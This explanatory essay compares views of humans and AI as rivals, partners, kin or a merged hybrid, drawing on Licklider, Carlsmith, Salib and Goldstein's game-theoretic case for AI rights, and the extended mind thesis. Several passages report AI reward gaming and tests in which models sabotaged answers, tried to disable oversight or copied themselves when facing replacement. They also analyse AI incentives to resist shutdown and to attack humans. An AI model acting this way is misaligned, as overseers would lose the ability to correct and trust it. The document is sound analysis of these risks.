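# Human versus AI, or human with AI: continuity, hybrid futures and the objections to merger

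## What the opposition says and what joining could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do tasks that once required human thought, such as translating a letter, choosing a chess move or writing a program. People often talk about AI as a contest between humans and machines, in large part because of fiction. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a paper on how people make sense of AI, describes the advanced, humanlike machine of science fiction as perhaps one of the most common ways people picture the technology, after decades of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*.

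The idea of a close partnership between person and computer, as an alternative to the contest, is older than either film. Other writers hold that AI is already part of human thinking, or that it descends from human culture much as children descend from their parents. Still others think a contest is coming and want people to join with the machines, in body or in mind, before it does.

### Two claims in one picture

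The opposition framing combines two claims. The first is that humans and AI are separate kinds of thing, so one can sensibly ask how each is doing. The second is that their interests conflict, so what one side gains the other tends to lose. Both claims appear in *The Merge*, a 2017 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He wrote that two species which both want to be dominant "are going to have conflict", since only one can be dominant.

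Humans and AI can be distinct without being in conflict. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the tree, the tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and these two clearly different species both thrive. An argument that moves from distinctness to conflict therefore needs a further premise, that there is some prize the two cannot share. People who agree that humans and AI are distinct disagree a good deal about whether there is one.

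People can also be in conflict over AI without seeing it as separate from humanity. In March 2026 a coalition that ran from the conservative Steve Bannon to labour unions and faith groups announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It has 34 principles, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who helped to coordinate it, called the present course a "race to replace", which suggests a conflict between humans and machines. Ekō, a campaign group collecting signatures for the declaration, tells readers in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) that AI "was built on our collective human knowledge and creativity", and names Elon Musk and Altman as the adversaries. On this account, the technology is a common inheritance and humans are fighting each other over who controls it. The declaration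 itself addresses both kinds of conflict. It calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, which would maintain a line between people and machines, and for holding executives criminally liable to other people when their products cause serious harm.

Someone who rejects the opposition framing can therefore reject either the claim that humans and AI are distinct or the claim that they are in conflict. The two-party view holds that they are separate parties but leaves open whether they are rivals or partners. The computer scientist Gerhard Fischer contrasts "AI versus Humans" with "AI and Humans", and both fit this view. In *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans*, he prefers the partnership because humans and computers are different and so can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) goes a little further and treats a person and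 an AI as one "joint cognitive system", but that system still consists of two agents, and the human keeps final authority.

Much technical work on AI safety also belongs here. Alignment means making an AI's aims fit those of the people it serves. The aim is to prevent the conflict while leaving the two parties as they are. (Which people it serves is a separate matter. An AI could fit its owner's aims perfectly and its users' aims badly, which is roughly what Ekō fears.)

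On the continuity view, no deep line divides humans from AI, because they share thinking, origins or evolution. On the merger view, humans should join with AI, bodily or mentally, partly to avoid conflict with it. Its supporters tend to accept both claims about where the world is heading, but hope that joining would make both false. On the successor view, AI could be humanity's rightful descendant even if biological humans die out.

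| | Interests conflict | Interests need not conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and AI are distinct | Opposition framing; two-party view, with AI as rival; merger view, before joining | Two-party view, with AI as partner; successor view |
| Humans and AI are not distinct | Ekō's campaign: the public against the companies that control a shared inheritance | Continuity view; merger view, after joining |

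The successor view does not fit its cell well. Its holders accept that machines may end up with everything and deny only that this is a defeat. They compare the machines to children, and parents do not normally lose when their children outlive them. Anyone who rejects that comparison will want to move the view one cell to the left.

Some writers also doubt that "AI" names a party at all. The linguist Emily Bender notes that the term covers programs that calculate the shape of a protein, pick a move in Go, transcribe speech or match photographs of a face. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that it does not refer to a coherent set of technologies "and it never has". Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, argues that AI is better understood as a relationship between people and artefacts that appear to do human mental work. An alarm clock has this relationship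 to the knocker-upper, who once went round waking workers for their shifts, and an abacus has it to mental arithmetic. Such artefacts can harm people by displacing their thinking, help them by enhancing it, or replace it without harm or benefit. Guest thinks talk that hides the human part makes it harder to see which is happening.

In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) applies the same suspicion to policy, arguing that talk of autonomous entities escaping oversight misdirects public concern. He wrote in September 2026, after a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction.

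These are good objections to treating everything called AI as one opponent with one will. They are weaker against the narrower claim that a particular system, given a goal and the means to act on it, can do things its users did not want. That can be true even if a chess program and a protein model do not form a single party.

### Degrees of joining

"Merging with AI" and "becoming a hybrid" cover situations that have little in common. Broadly, a hybrid is any person, group or society whose thoughts and actions depend on human and machine parts working together.

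Occasional use is at the mild end, as when a traveller has a chatbot translate a photo of a menu. Steady reliance begins when the person would manage noticeably worse without the tool, like a driver who follows a navigation app on every trip and no longer remembers the layout of the town. Fischer raises this worry about his own preferred approach, and asks the same about calculators and arithmetic, and about spelling correctors and spelling.

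A brain-computer interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. For example, a paralysed woman with electrodes implanted in the part of her brain that controls movement could move a cursor on a screen by trying to move her hand. Her device only carries signals out of the brain. One that also sent signals into it could directly change what she sees or feels, even if the surgery were much the same.

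Replacing brain tissue goes further than adding an implant. Its extreme form is uploading, which means recreating a person's mind on a computer, either all at once or by replacing the brain piece by piece. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, imagined the gradual version. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models that layer. The patient can press a button to let the program stand in for the tissue, and release it to switch back. Once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the program controls a new one.

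Moravec wanted all this "without loss of personal identity". In philosophy, personal identity is whatever makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another time. A woman of eighty is the same person as the girl in her school photograph, though almost everything about her has changed, while identical twins are two people however alike they are. The question about Moravec's patient is whether she wakes up in the new body or somebody exactly like her does.

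The last kind of joining happens to a society, and nobody in it needs an implant or even a phone. Fischer gives the example of major tennis tournaments, where cameras track the ball, a computer rules it in or out, and neither the players nor the referee can challenge the call. A tax office or a court might also run on a mixture of human and machine decisions. The five cases therefore do not quite form a progression, because a country could hand over most of its decisions to machines without any change to its citizens' brains.

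An argument that is sound for one of these cases may be useless for another. For example, the claim that people are free to stop is true of the traveller, less true of the driver, and doubtful for somebody who would need an operation to stop. The tennis player can escape the computer's ruling only by not playing. Worries about personal identity are serious for Moravec's patient but irrelevant to someone translating a menu.

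The same goes for arguments in favour. Altman allows that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or becoming close friends with a chatbot, but he wants one because he thinks two separate species would fight. Friends are still separate, so his reasoning, if it works, supports a much closer union than friendship. He says the merge has already begun because phones direct people's days and feeds set their moods, but this is evidence only of steady reliance.

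### From Licklider to Altman

Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, supported his proposal with a small experiment on himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs. Once, he needed to compare six experimental results on the intelligibility of speech, and no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took him hours to put the figures into comparable form and a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it does show what kind of help he wanted.

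He distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the person's reach or sight. In the opposite case, which he called "humanly extended machines", engineers try to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to do whatever the machine cannot. More than sixty years later, Fischer complained about the same arrangement, in which systems use people as stopgaps.

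Licklider thought that in a true partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions and judge the results. They would also handle situations that are each very unlikely but together often too likely to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the routine work between decisions. It could also suggest courses of action and evaluate them in a simple way. He expected that in many operations the two contributions would blend so completely that an observer would have trouble separating them.

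All this required speed. He described a commander trying to direct a battle with the computers of the day, who formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, after the battle is over, receives a 20-foot sheet of paper covered in numbers. It also required a new way of giving instructions. He noted that computers had to be told which steps to take, while people can be given a goal and left to work out how to reach it, and he wanted computers that could accept goals too. Alignment becomes a pressing problem at about that point, because a machine that finds its own way to a goal can find one that nobody intended.

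In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of such proposals, Tong (2026) credits Licklider with originating the idea of AI as a "co-equal" colleague. Tong contrasts him with Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed computers as instruments for strengthening a human intellect that stays in charge. The dispute over whether AI should be a teammate or a tool continues, but "co-equal" overstates what Licklider wrote. He gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant, and he left the goals to people.

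Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that in the distant future machines alone would do most of the thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980, which would leave five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it. The 15, he added, might be 10 or 500. The classic statement of human-computer partnership therefore treated it as temporary, though its length was very uncertain, and the essay does not explain what would become of the human partner afterwards.

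Haraway (2016), in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, first published in 1985, described the relation between organism and machine as a "border war" and said that everyone was already a hybrid of the two. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, looked forward to a world where humanity has given way to "its own artificial progeny". The inventor Ray Kurzweil says AI is "not an alien invasion", since it comes from within humanity. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects tiny robots in the blood vessels to connect brains to the cloud in the late 2030s. He told WNYC Studios that the non-biological part of such a hybrid would come to predominate.

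Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" in 2017. By May 2026, as The Nation (2026) pointed out, he was writing that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them". An implant could count as a tool, so the two statements do not strictly conflict. But a person can put most tools down, and Altman argued in 2017 that humanity would be safest with no second party left to compete against.

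## The case for treating humans and AI as two parties

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a much shorter argument that shares Altman's premise that humans and AI would be two species. It opens his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, which is about how agents with different values should treat each other and when it is right to seek or share power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do.

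### The second species argument

The argument's one premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith sometimes makes the same point by saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

He also says that the logic is "very far from airtight". One reason is that AI, unlike the aliens in a film, is something people get to build. He offers the comparison to prompt an intuition, and it needs at least three more assumptions to become an argument for danger. The second species must have goals of its own, because a stronger species that wanted exactly what humans want would be welcome. It must be able to get its way. There must also be something both species want but cannot share, an assumption that any argument from distinctness to conflict needs.

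Carlsmith expects separate goals because he doubts that intelligence leads agents to the same values. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he contrasted values with mathematics. Most people expect advanced aliens to agree with us about mathematics, because it has right answers. But however much engineers improve a chess program, it will keep playing chess and will not start helping the meek.

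This leaves open whether engineers could give an AI good goals to begin with. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, give reasons to think it is hard. Engineers train a modern AI by rewarding it when it does what they want, rather than by writing a goal into it, and many different goals can fit the same rewards. One team trained an AI to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course. The AI learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few balloons repeatedly, and never finished the race. Another AI learned to collect apples, and also shields to protect itself from monsters. When its trainers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

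These are small failures in games, but in 2026 AI agents also acted against their developers' instructions outside games. This is evidence that what AI agents do can differ from what people want.

Salib and Goldstein compare training with evolution. Natural selection rewarded only passing on genes, yet it produced people who want comfort and emotional wellbeing for their own sake. If the comparison holds, an AI could come entirely from human culture and still pursue something no human would choose. This is probably the best reason to treat humans and AI as distinct parties, because it holds even if everything said about their common origin is true.

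AGI would meet the assumption about power almost by definition, and Salib and Goldstein think less capable systems would meet it too. Even a system less intelligent than a person could copy itself instantly and work around the clock. Humans and AIs would also want some of the same things, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, energy and money. And no system can reach its goal after someone has switched it off. An AI with no interest in humans could therefore still come into conflict with them over resources or over whether they can switch it off.

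Tests provide some evidence of this. Researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, or copied what they took to be themselves to another server. Models behaved this way when it served the objective they had in the test, so the results are better evidence of what they can do than of how often they would do it.

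### The octopus and the bear

Carlsmith himself is uneasy about how much the argument leaves out. He thinks inventing a species involves much more than the words "tool" and "competitor" cover, and he would add "fellow creature" even before anyone knows whether an AI can feel anything.

Carlsmith's example of a better meeting is the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*. Craig Foster, a burned-out filmmaker, dives every day into a kelp forest off South Africa and visits an octopus there. She is wary at first. One day he moves his hand slightly towards her, and she reaches out and touches it. Foster is gentle mostly by being patient. He keeps coming back, lets the octopus decide how close to come, and does not assume that he already knows what she is. Carlsmith thinks people do make that assumption about AI, and so stop inquiring too early, when they take a chatbot for a person or declare that it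 is "just" statistics.

Carlsmith admits that Foster had little to fear from an octopus. Timothy Treadwell, the subject of *Grizzly Man*, spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said that Treadwell had acted as if he were working with people in bear costumes. Carlsmith says AI is the reverse case, a nonhuman in a human costume. Companies train these systems to seem human, and some systems may have incentives to seem more human than they are.

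Carlsmith does not conclude that Treadwell was wrong to care about the bears. He thinks bears really are fellow creatures, and that some AIs may be too. They can be dangerous and still be fellow creatures, just as an enemy soldier with a rifle can still have fears and a family. So gentleness towards an unfamiliar mind has to go together with precautions, and Treadwell could have carried bear spray and still loved the bears.

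Much of the lecture is about how precautions can also make things worse. If you believe that nothing guarantees good outcomes and that other agents, however clever, will not come to share your values, leaving the future to them looks reckless, and controlling as much of it as you can looks safer. An AI that reasoned this way about humans would reach the same conclusion, and the risk that humans might shut it down would give it another reason to seek control. Its attempts to prevent a shutdown would give humans more reason to try one, and the two could end up in a fight that neither wanted at the start.

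Carlsmith notices that the same reasoning applies between humans, though people who worry about AI often talk as if humanity shared one set of values. A libertarian and a utilitarian may agree on many of today's choices, but they would probably want very different worlds if each could rearrange every atom. If you took the argument seriously enough, it might set you against your best friend or your own mother.

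Most people do not try to seize total power before their family members can, even when their goals differ, partly because of affection and partly because nobody is able to. Among strangers with different values, courts and markets prevent much of the conflict without requiring people to agree on what matters most. The argument that separate goals lead to conflict therefore depends on what institutions the two parties share, and humans and AIs currently share hardly any.

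### Why each side may strike first

Salib and Goldstein ask what would happen if AIs had legal rights. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an independent forum post that takes up their model, calls the model a notable exception in a field with almost no formal analysis of humans and AGIs as players in the same game.

They begin with three conditions for a serious conflict: the AI's goals conflict with human goals, it can anticipate what others will do, and it has moderate power. An AI has a goal, in their sense, as long as its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others, so it need not be conscious. Its power is moderate if people cannot reliably control it and it cannot reliably defeat them. People could turn off a weaker AI, and no law would make any difference with a much stronger one.

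They then consider current law, under which an AI is its owner's property and the owner may delete, copy or retrain it at will. A company has good reason to do so, since a system whose goals overlap 80 per cent with its own is worth much more to it than one at 40 per cent. If the AI resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the owner. The AI can work this out in advance, so it has reason to see nearly everyone as a threat. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone bears the risk of retaliation.

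In the resulting game, each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack can include shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them, and an AI attack is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. A partial attack invites reprisals, so an attacker will try to make the other side permanently powerless. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans' payoff.

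| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Suppose that if the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If the humans keep the peace, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping it too. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans, who face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result.

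Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be switched off, combined with a duty to work for their owners. Humans would "exploit" AIs rather than attack them, and AIs would obey rather than rebel. This arrangement would be stable if it gave the AIs 1,500 and the humans 3,500, because the AIs would get more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting, and the humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

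But suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 to the attacker instead of 5,000. The humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with 2,999, and they would do better to leave the AIs alone. The AIs would then do better to attack, so a modest change in one number removes the peaceful outcome. Humans would also have to give something up every day they honoured such a right, so AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

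### What contracts are meant to change

Salib and Goldstein's proposed remedy is to give AIs the private rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce contracts for ordinary goods and services. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use as it liked.

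Without a court, each side of such a bargain is tempted to take what the other provides and give nothing back. If both expect this, neither bothers to trade, and each is left with 1. Once a court can make the party who cheats pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2 and honest trade brings 3. These are tiny sums next to the 5,000 that an attacker might win. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can go on. After 1,667 honest exchanges each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start. The large game now looks like this:

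| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The other two rights keep the bargains fair. If an AI could not own anything, its owner could take whatever it earned. If people could destroy it at will, their offers would be closer to threats. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right humans have. They think rights to privacy, to unsupervised copying and to self-improvement would make humans less safe, and they leave open whether AIs should be able to vote.

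They also point to evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they come from trade between humans, who can't quickly make many copies of themselves as an AI might.

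Trade does not remove the danger in the second table either. If either side expects an attack, it still does better to attack than to trade. The peaceful outcome is now stable and much better for both, but it depends on each side expecting the other to choose it. Carlsmith worried about mistrust of this kind. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would help here too, as a public signal, requiring some sacrifice, that humans intend to trade.

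### Where the model may fail

One objection is that humans may run out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with comparative advantage, the economic idea that a person can be worth hiring even for work the employer does better. Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays Betty $300 to do it in an hour. Similarly, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers so that it could use its computing power to find primes.

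But this works only if the AI is short of something humans do not use up. If it is short of computer chips, it can keep people alive without using up what it lacks, since nobody needs chips to live. If it is short of energy, every worker consumes what it needs most, and the paper says it would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Human safety would therefore depend on which resource happened to be scarce.

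The figure of 1,667 exchanges also assumes that a distant gain is worth as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more exchanges, but that is true only if future gains are discounted very little. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which passes 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. This condition may be easy to meet if humans and AIs strike millions of bargains a day, but it is hard to meet if either side expects the balance of power to shift soon, because the side about to fall behind has reason to act now. The game must also have no known last round, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If both sides knew when trade would end, each would plan to attack just before the end, then earlier still to act before the other.

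Critics can also say that rights would make AIs rich enough to win a war against humans. Salib and Goldstein answer that AIs would have reason to fight only if winning were worth more than continued trade. In their example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of victory. Each side could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would gain from a settlement that also shared out the fifth that war would have destroyed. An AI certain to win with little destruction would have no such reason to settle. Salib and Goldstein say that with very powerful systems "We are dead either way," so rights make no difference.

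Another fair question is whether law has any force between parties who could destroy each other. The paper offers a decent reply, which is that law can affect the people around an AI without binding the AI directly. A judge will not enforce an AI's contract if the AI is property under the statute, and a company will not open a bank account for a model it has retired unless somebody makes it.

The game's most important simplification, for the wider dispute over opposition, is that it has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". The authors follow standard models of war in this, and they say that many copies of one AI with the same goal might well act as a single player. Humans are harder to treat as one player because, by the authors' account, the company that deletes an AI gains while everyone else shares the danger, so their interests conflict before the game starts. The same company would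 probably lose most from AI rights, since it would no longer own what it had built. The game is also about attacks, so it leaves out gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as machines replace people.

The authors say that the situation could be modeled differently, and that they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. The numbers are therefore not evidence that humans and AIs will fight. But under the model's assumptions, two parties with different goals and no affection for each other can have good reasons to keep the peace.

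### Tools, rivals and partners

Other writers reject the idea that humans and AI are either rivals or kin. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, a piece for the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that current machines are not agents because they do not act with forethought and intention, regulate their own conduct or reflect on it. She calls the opposite view an increasingly dominant mistake. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expressed that view on *The Daily Show*, saying that AI is an agent and not a tool because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan argues that when people say AI is taking power, the power is really going to those who design and control the machines.

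Margaryan also rejects describing AI as a collaborator. She argues that collaborators need similar standing, with comparable intentions and responsibility, and that calling a program a collaborator blurs the difference between persons and artefacts. She cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that AI systems should be developed as intelligent tools that help people flourish rather than as proxies for human agency. On the tool view, humans and AI are even more distinct than Carlsmith supposes, but only humans count as a party.

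Fischer draws the line differently. He uses "AI versus Humans" to mean replacing people, which doesn't require a hostile machine, and "AI and Humans" to mean helping people do more. The same program can do either. ChatGPT replaces the writer when someone reads out its speech unchanged, but helps when they treat the text as a draft and rewrite it from experience. Similarly, a self-driving car replaces the driver, while a system that supports the driver does not. Fischer welcomes replacement for dull, dirty or dangerous work. He also asked ChatGPT which description fitted it, and its answer was that OpenAI's approach was "AI and Humans". This is weak evidence, since a company's product describing the company's intentions is close to advertising.

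It was easier to see AI as a tool when a program did one thing and stopped. According to figures from early 2026 that Salib and Goldstein cite, the longest tasks AI systems could carry out would take a person less than a day, and companies are working to extend that limit. Unlike a hammer, a system that spends hours on a programming job has to choose its own intermediate steps, notice when one fails and try another, which looks much like forethought and self-regulation.

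Margaryan could reply that it only looks that way, since there is no intention behind it, and she may be right. But the risk that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on behaviour, and the boat that circled in the lagoon missed the finish without needing any intentions. Few people think that a company has feelings apart from those of its members, yet it can pursue aims that its customers dislike, and the law treats it as a party that can sue and be sued. The tool view is stronger on responsibility. If an AI does damage, it makes sense to ask who built it, who set it to work and who profited, and calling it an agent can help those people avoid responsibility.

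Ober and Tasioulas's position, as Margaryan reports it, holds up better because it concerns how people ought to build AI. An AI that ignores its instructions does not refute this position, since Ober and Tasioulas can say that its makers failed to build a tool or never tried to. The position is difficult to put into practice, though. Fischer's speaker can rewrite the draft before the speech, but an AI agent that changes a program, installs it and then repairs whatever broke leaves no draft to rewrite. Somebody has to decide beforehand which steps need a person's approval, and every approval uses up some of the time the agent saves.

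## The case that AI is already part of human thinking

The continuity view can begin by denying that AI lies outside the person who uses it, an assumption usually shared by people who argue over whether AI is a tool, a rival or a partner. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, a claim known as the extended mind thesis. Their examples were notebooks, slide rules and Scrabble tiles. According to a footnote, Clark is listed first because he believed the thesis more strongly than Chalmers did.

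### Tetris and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers' first argument is about thinking as a process. They imagine a woman at a screen who has to judge whether a shape will fit into a socket. She can turn the shape in her imagination, or press a button that turns it on the screen. In a third case, set in the future, she has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Most people would accept that the implant does some of her thinking. But the implant and the computer both turn the shape for her, and the obvious difference is that the implant is inside her skull. Clark and Chalmers say we cannot appeal to the skull here, because the dispute is about whether the skull is the boundary of the mind.

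Players of the video game Tetris can turn a piece in their heads or on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a piece by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players often turn a piece on the screen to find out whether it will fit, not just to position it.

Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from such cases, now known as the parity principle. When a person works on a task, part of the world may do a job that we would readily call part of their thinking if it happened in their head. Under this rule, that part of the world is part of their thinking.

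A critic who is sure that the button does no thinking can use the same rule to conclude that the implant does none either. The rule only requires us to treat the two cases alike, so the argument is as strong as our confidence that the implant does some thinking.

### Otto's notebook

The second argument is about beliefs rather than processes. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it, just as people believe thousands of things they are not thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook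 does for him what memory does for Inga.

Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative explanation that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, calling it "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory, and Otto uses his notebook as constantly as she uses her memory. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. The best explanation is that the two men believe different things, although their brains are the same.

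Under the thesis, much of the mind is still inside the head. Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone, and they do not suggest that the notebook is conscious.

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make the notebook count as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure about the last condition, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also expect borderline cases with no definite answer. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail to meet these conditions unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", a description that now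 fits many people.

### Creatures made partly of tools

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark argued that humans have always made tools part of themselves, and that the human mind normally works partly through outside objects. The 1998 paper had already suggested how this could happen within one lifetime, as when a child who learns arithmetic with pencil and paper develops a brain that does part of the work and relies on the page for the rest.

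Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, attribute humanity's distinctive success as a species to this ability, citing the 2003 book, but note that some philosophers disagree. Other researchers have applied the idea of extended thinking to spiders, plants and slime moulds. If they are right, the ability may not be especially human.

If Clark is right, human minds have not been purely biological for a very long time, so there is no such mind to defend against machines. But this does not show that any particular machine is welcome, since some could still be harmful.

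### A caterer and her assistant

Nadia, a hypothetical caterer, has used an AI assistant with long-term memory every working day for two years. She tells it which clients have allergies, what her suppliers charge and which venues have a decent oven. Before each job, she asks it what she needs to know.

One way to give a language model a memory like this is to let it draw on an outside store of text. Smart and colleagues built such a system, "Digital Andy", to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications into 7,931 paragraphs, and a program turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the program converts it the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer. If Nadia's assistant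 works like this, one program chooses which of her notes are relevant and another rewrites them before she sees anything, whereas Otto reads his own handwritten notes directly.

How she does on the four conditions depends on what the assistant is giving her.

| Condition | A note she dictated | A pattern the assistant inferred | A new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady presence | Passes | Passes | Passes |
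| Easy access | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Automatic trust | Usually passes | Depends on her habits | Passes only if she does not check |
| Earlier endorsement | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Nadia meets the criterion of steady presence because she hardly ever plans a job without the assistant. She also remembers some of her clients' allergies herself, but this does not matter much. Smart and colleagues imagine Inga looking up the museum's address although she could have remembered it, and see no reason why her ability to remember it should disqualify the notebook. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper uses the paper even if they could have done the sum in their head. It would matter if Nadia asked the assistant out of habit and then ignored the reply.

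An occasional network failure would not matter much either, since Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and Inga can't consult her memory while asleep. A search that often returned the wrong client's notes would be a more serious problem, because the right information would be missing when it was needed.

The trust condition, that a person accepts the information automatically, is harder to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not accept a language model's output this way, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, Nadia meets the condition if she believes whatever the assistant tells her but stops meeting it once she learns to check, so the assistant would count as part of her mind only while she used it carelessly.

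*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of "AI extenders", which does not require automatic trust. An extender is an AI so closely tied to a person's thinking that removing it would also remove the ability it provided. Nadia could then check her assistant's work and still count as extended. But this definition is mostly about dependence, and people depend on many things that are not part of them.

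It may be better to let trust vary by subject. Clark and Chalmers do this with people when they say that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, although he holds none of her other beliefs. Nadia might accept what the assistant says about a walnut allergy she reported herself, but check what it says about food law.

The last condition most clearly separates the assistant from the notebook. When Nadia asks for a menu without nuts for forty people, much of the reply is something nobody had written down before. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Osler (2025) imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot that records their conversations. She thinks he meets the criteria for closely integrated remembering. One day the chatbot lists the nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among his favourite places, and he wanders round Manhattan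 looking for a place he "remembers". Osler says that Otto and the chatbot produced this false memory together, because the chatbot had become part of how he remembers.

Perhaps so, but it is hard to say that Otto believed in the museum before he asked. His notebook entry about 53rd Street is on the page even when the notebook is shut, whereas the chatbot may have made up the museum while replying and might have given a different list an hour later. A standing belief needs something that persists, so invented answers seem more like beliefs Otto acquires than beliefs he already held.

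Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, call creative work "midtended" when it falls somewhere between what a person steers from within and what outside processes add. If Nadia starts a letter to a client and accepts an AI assistant's suggestion for the last paragraph, she meant to write the letter but didn't have that paragraph in mind until she saw it.

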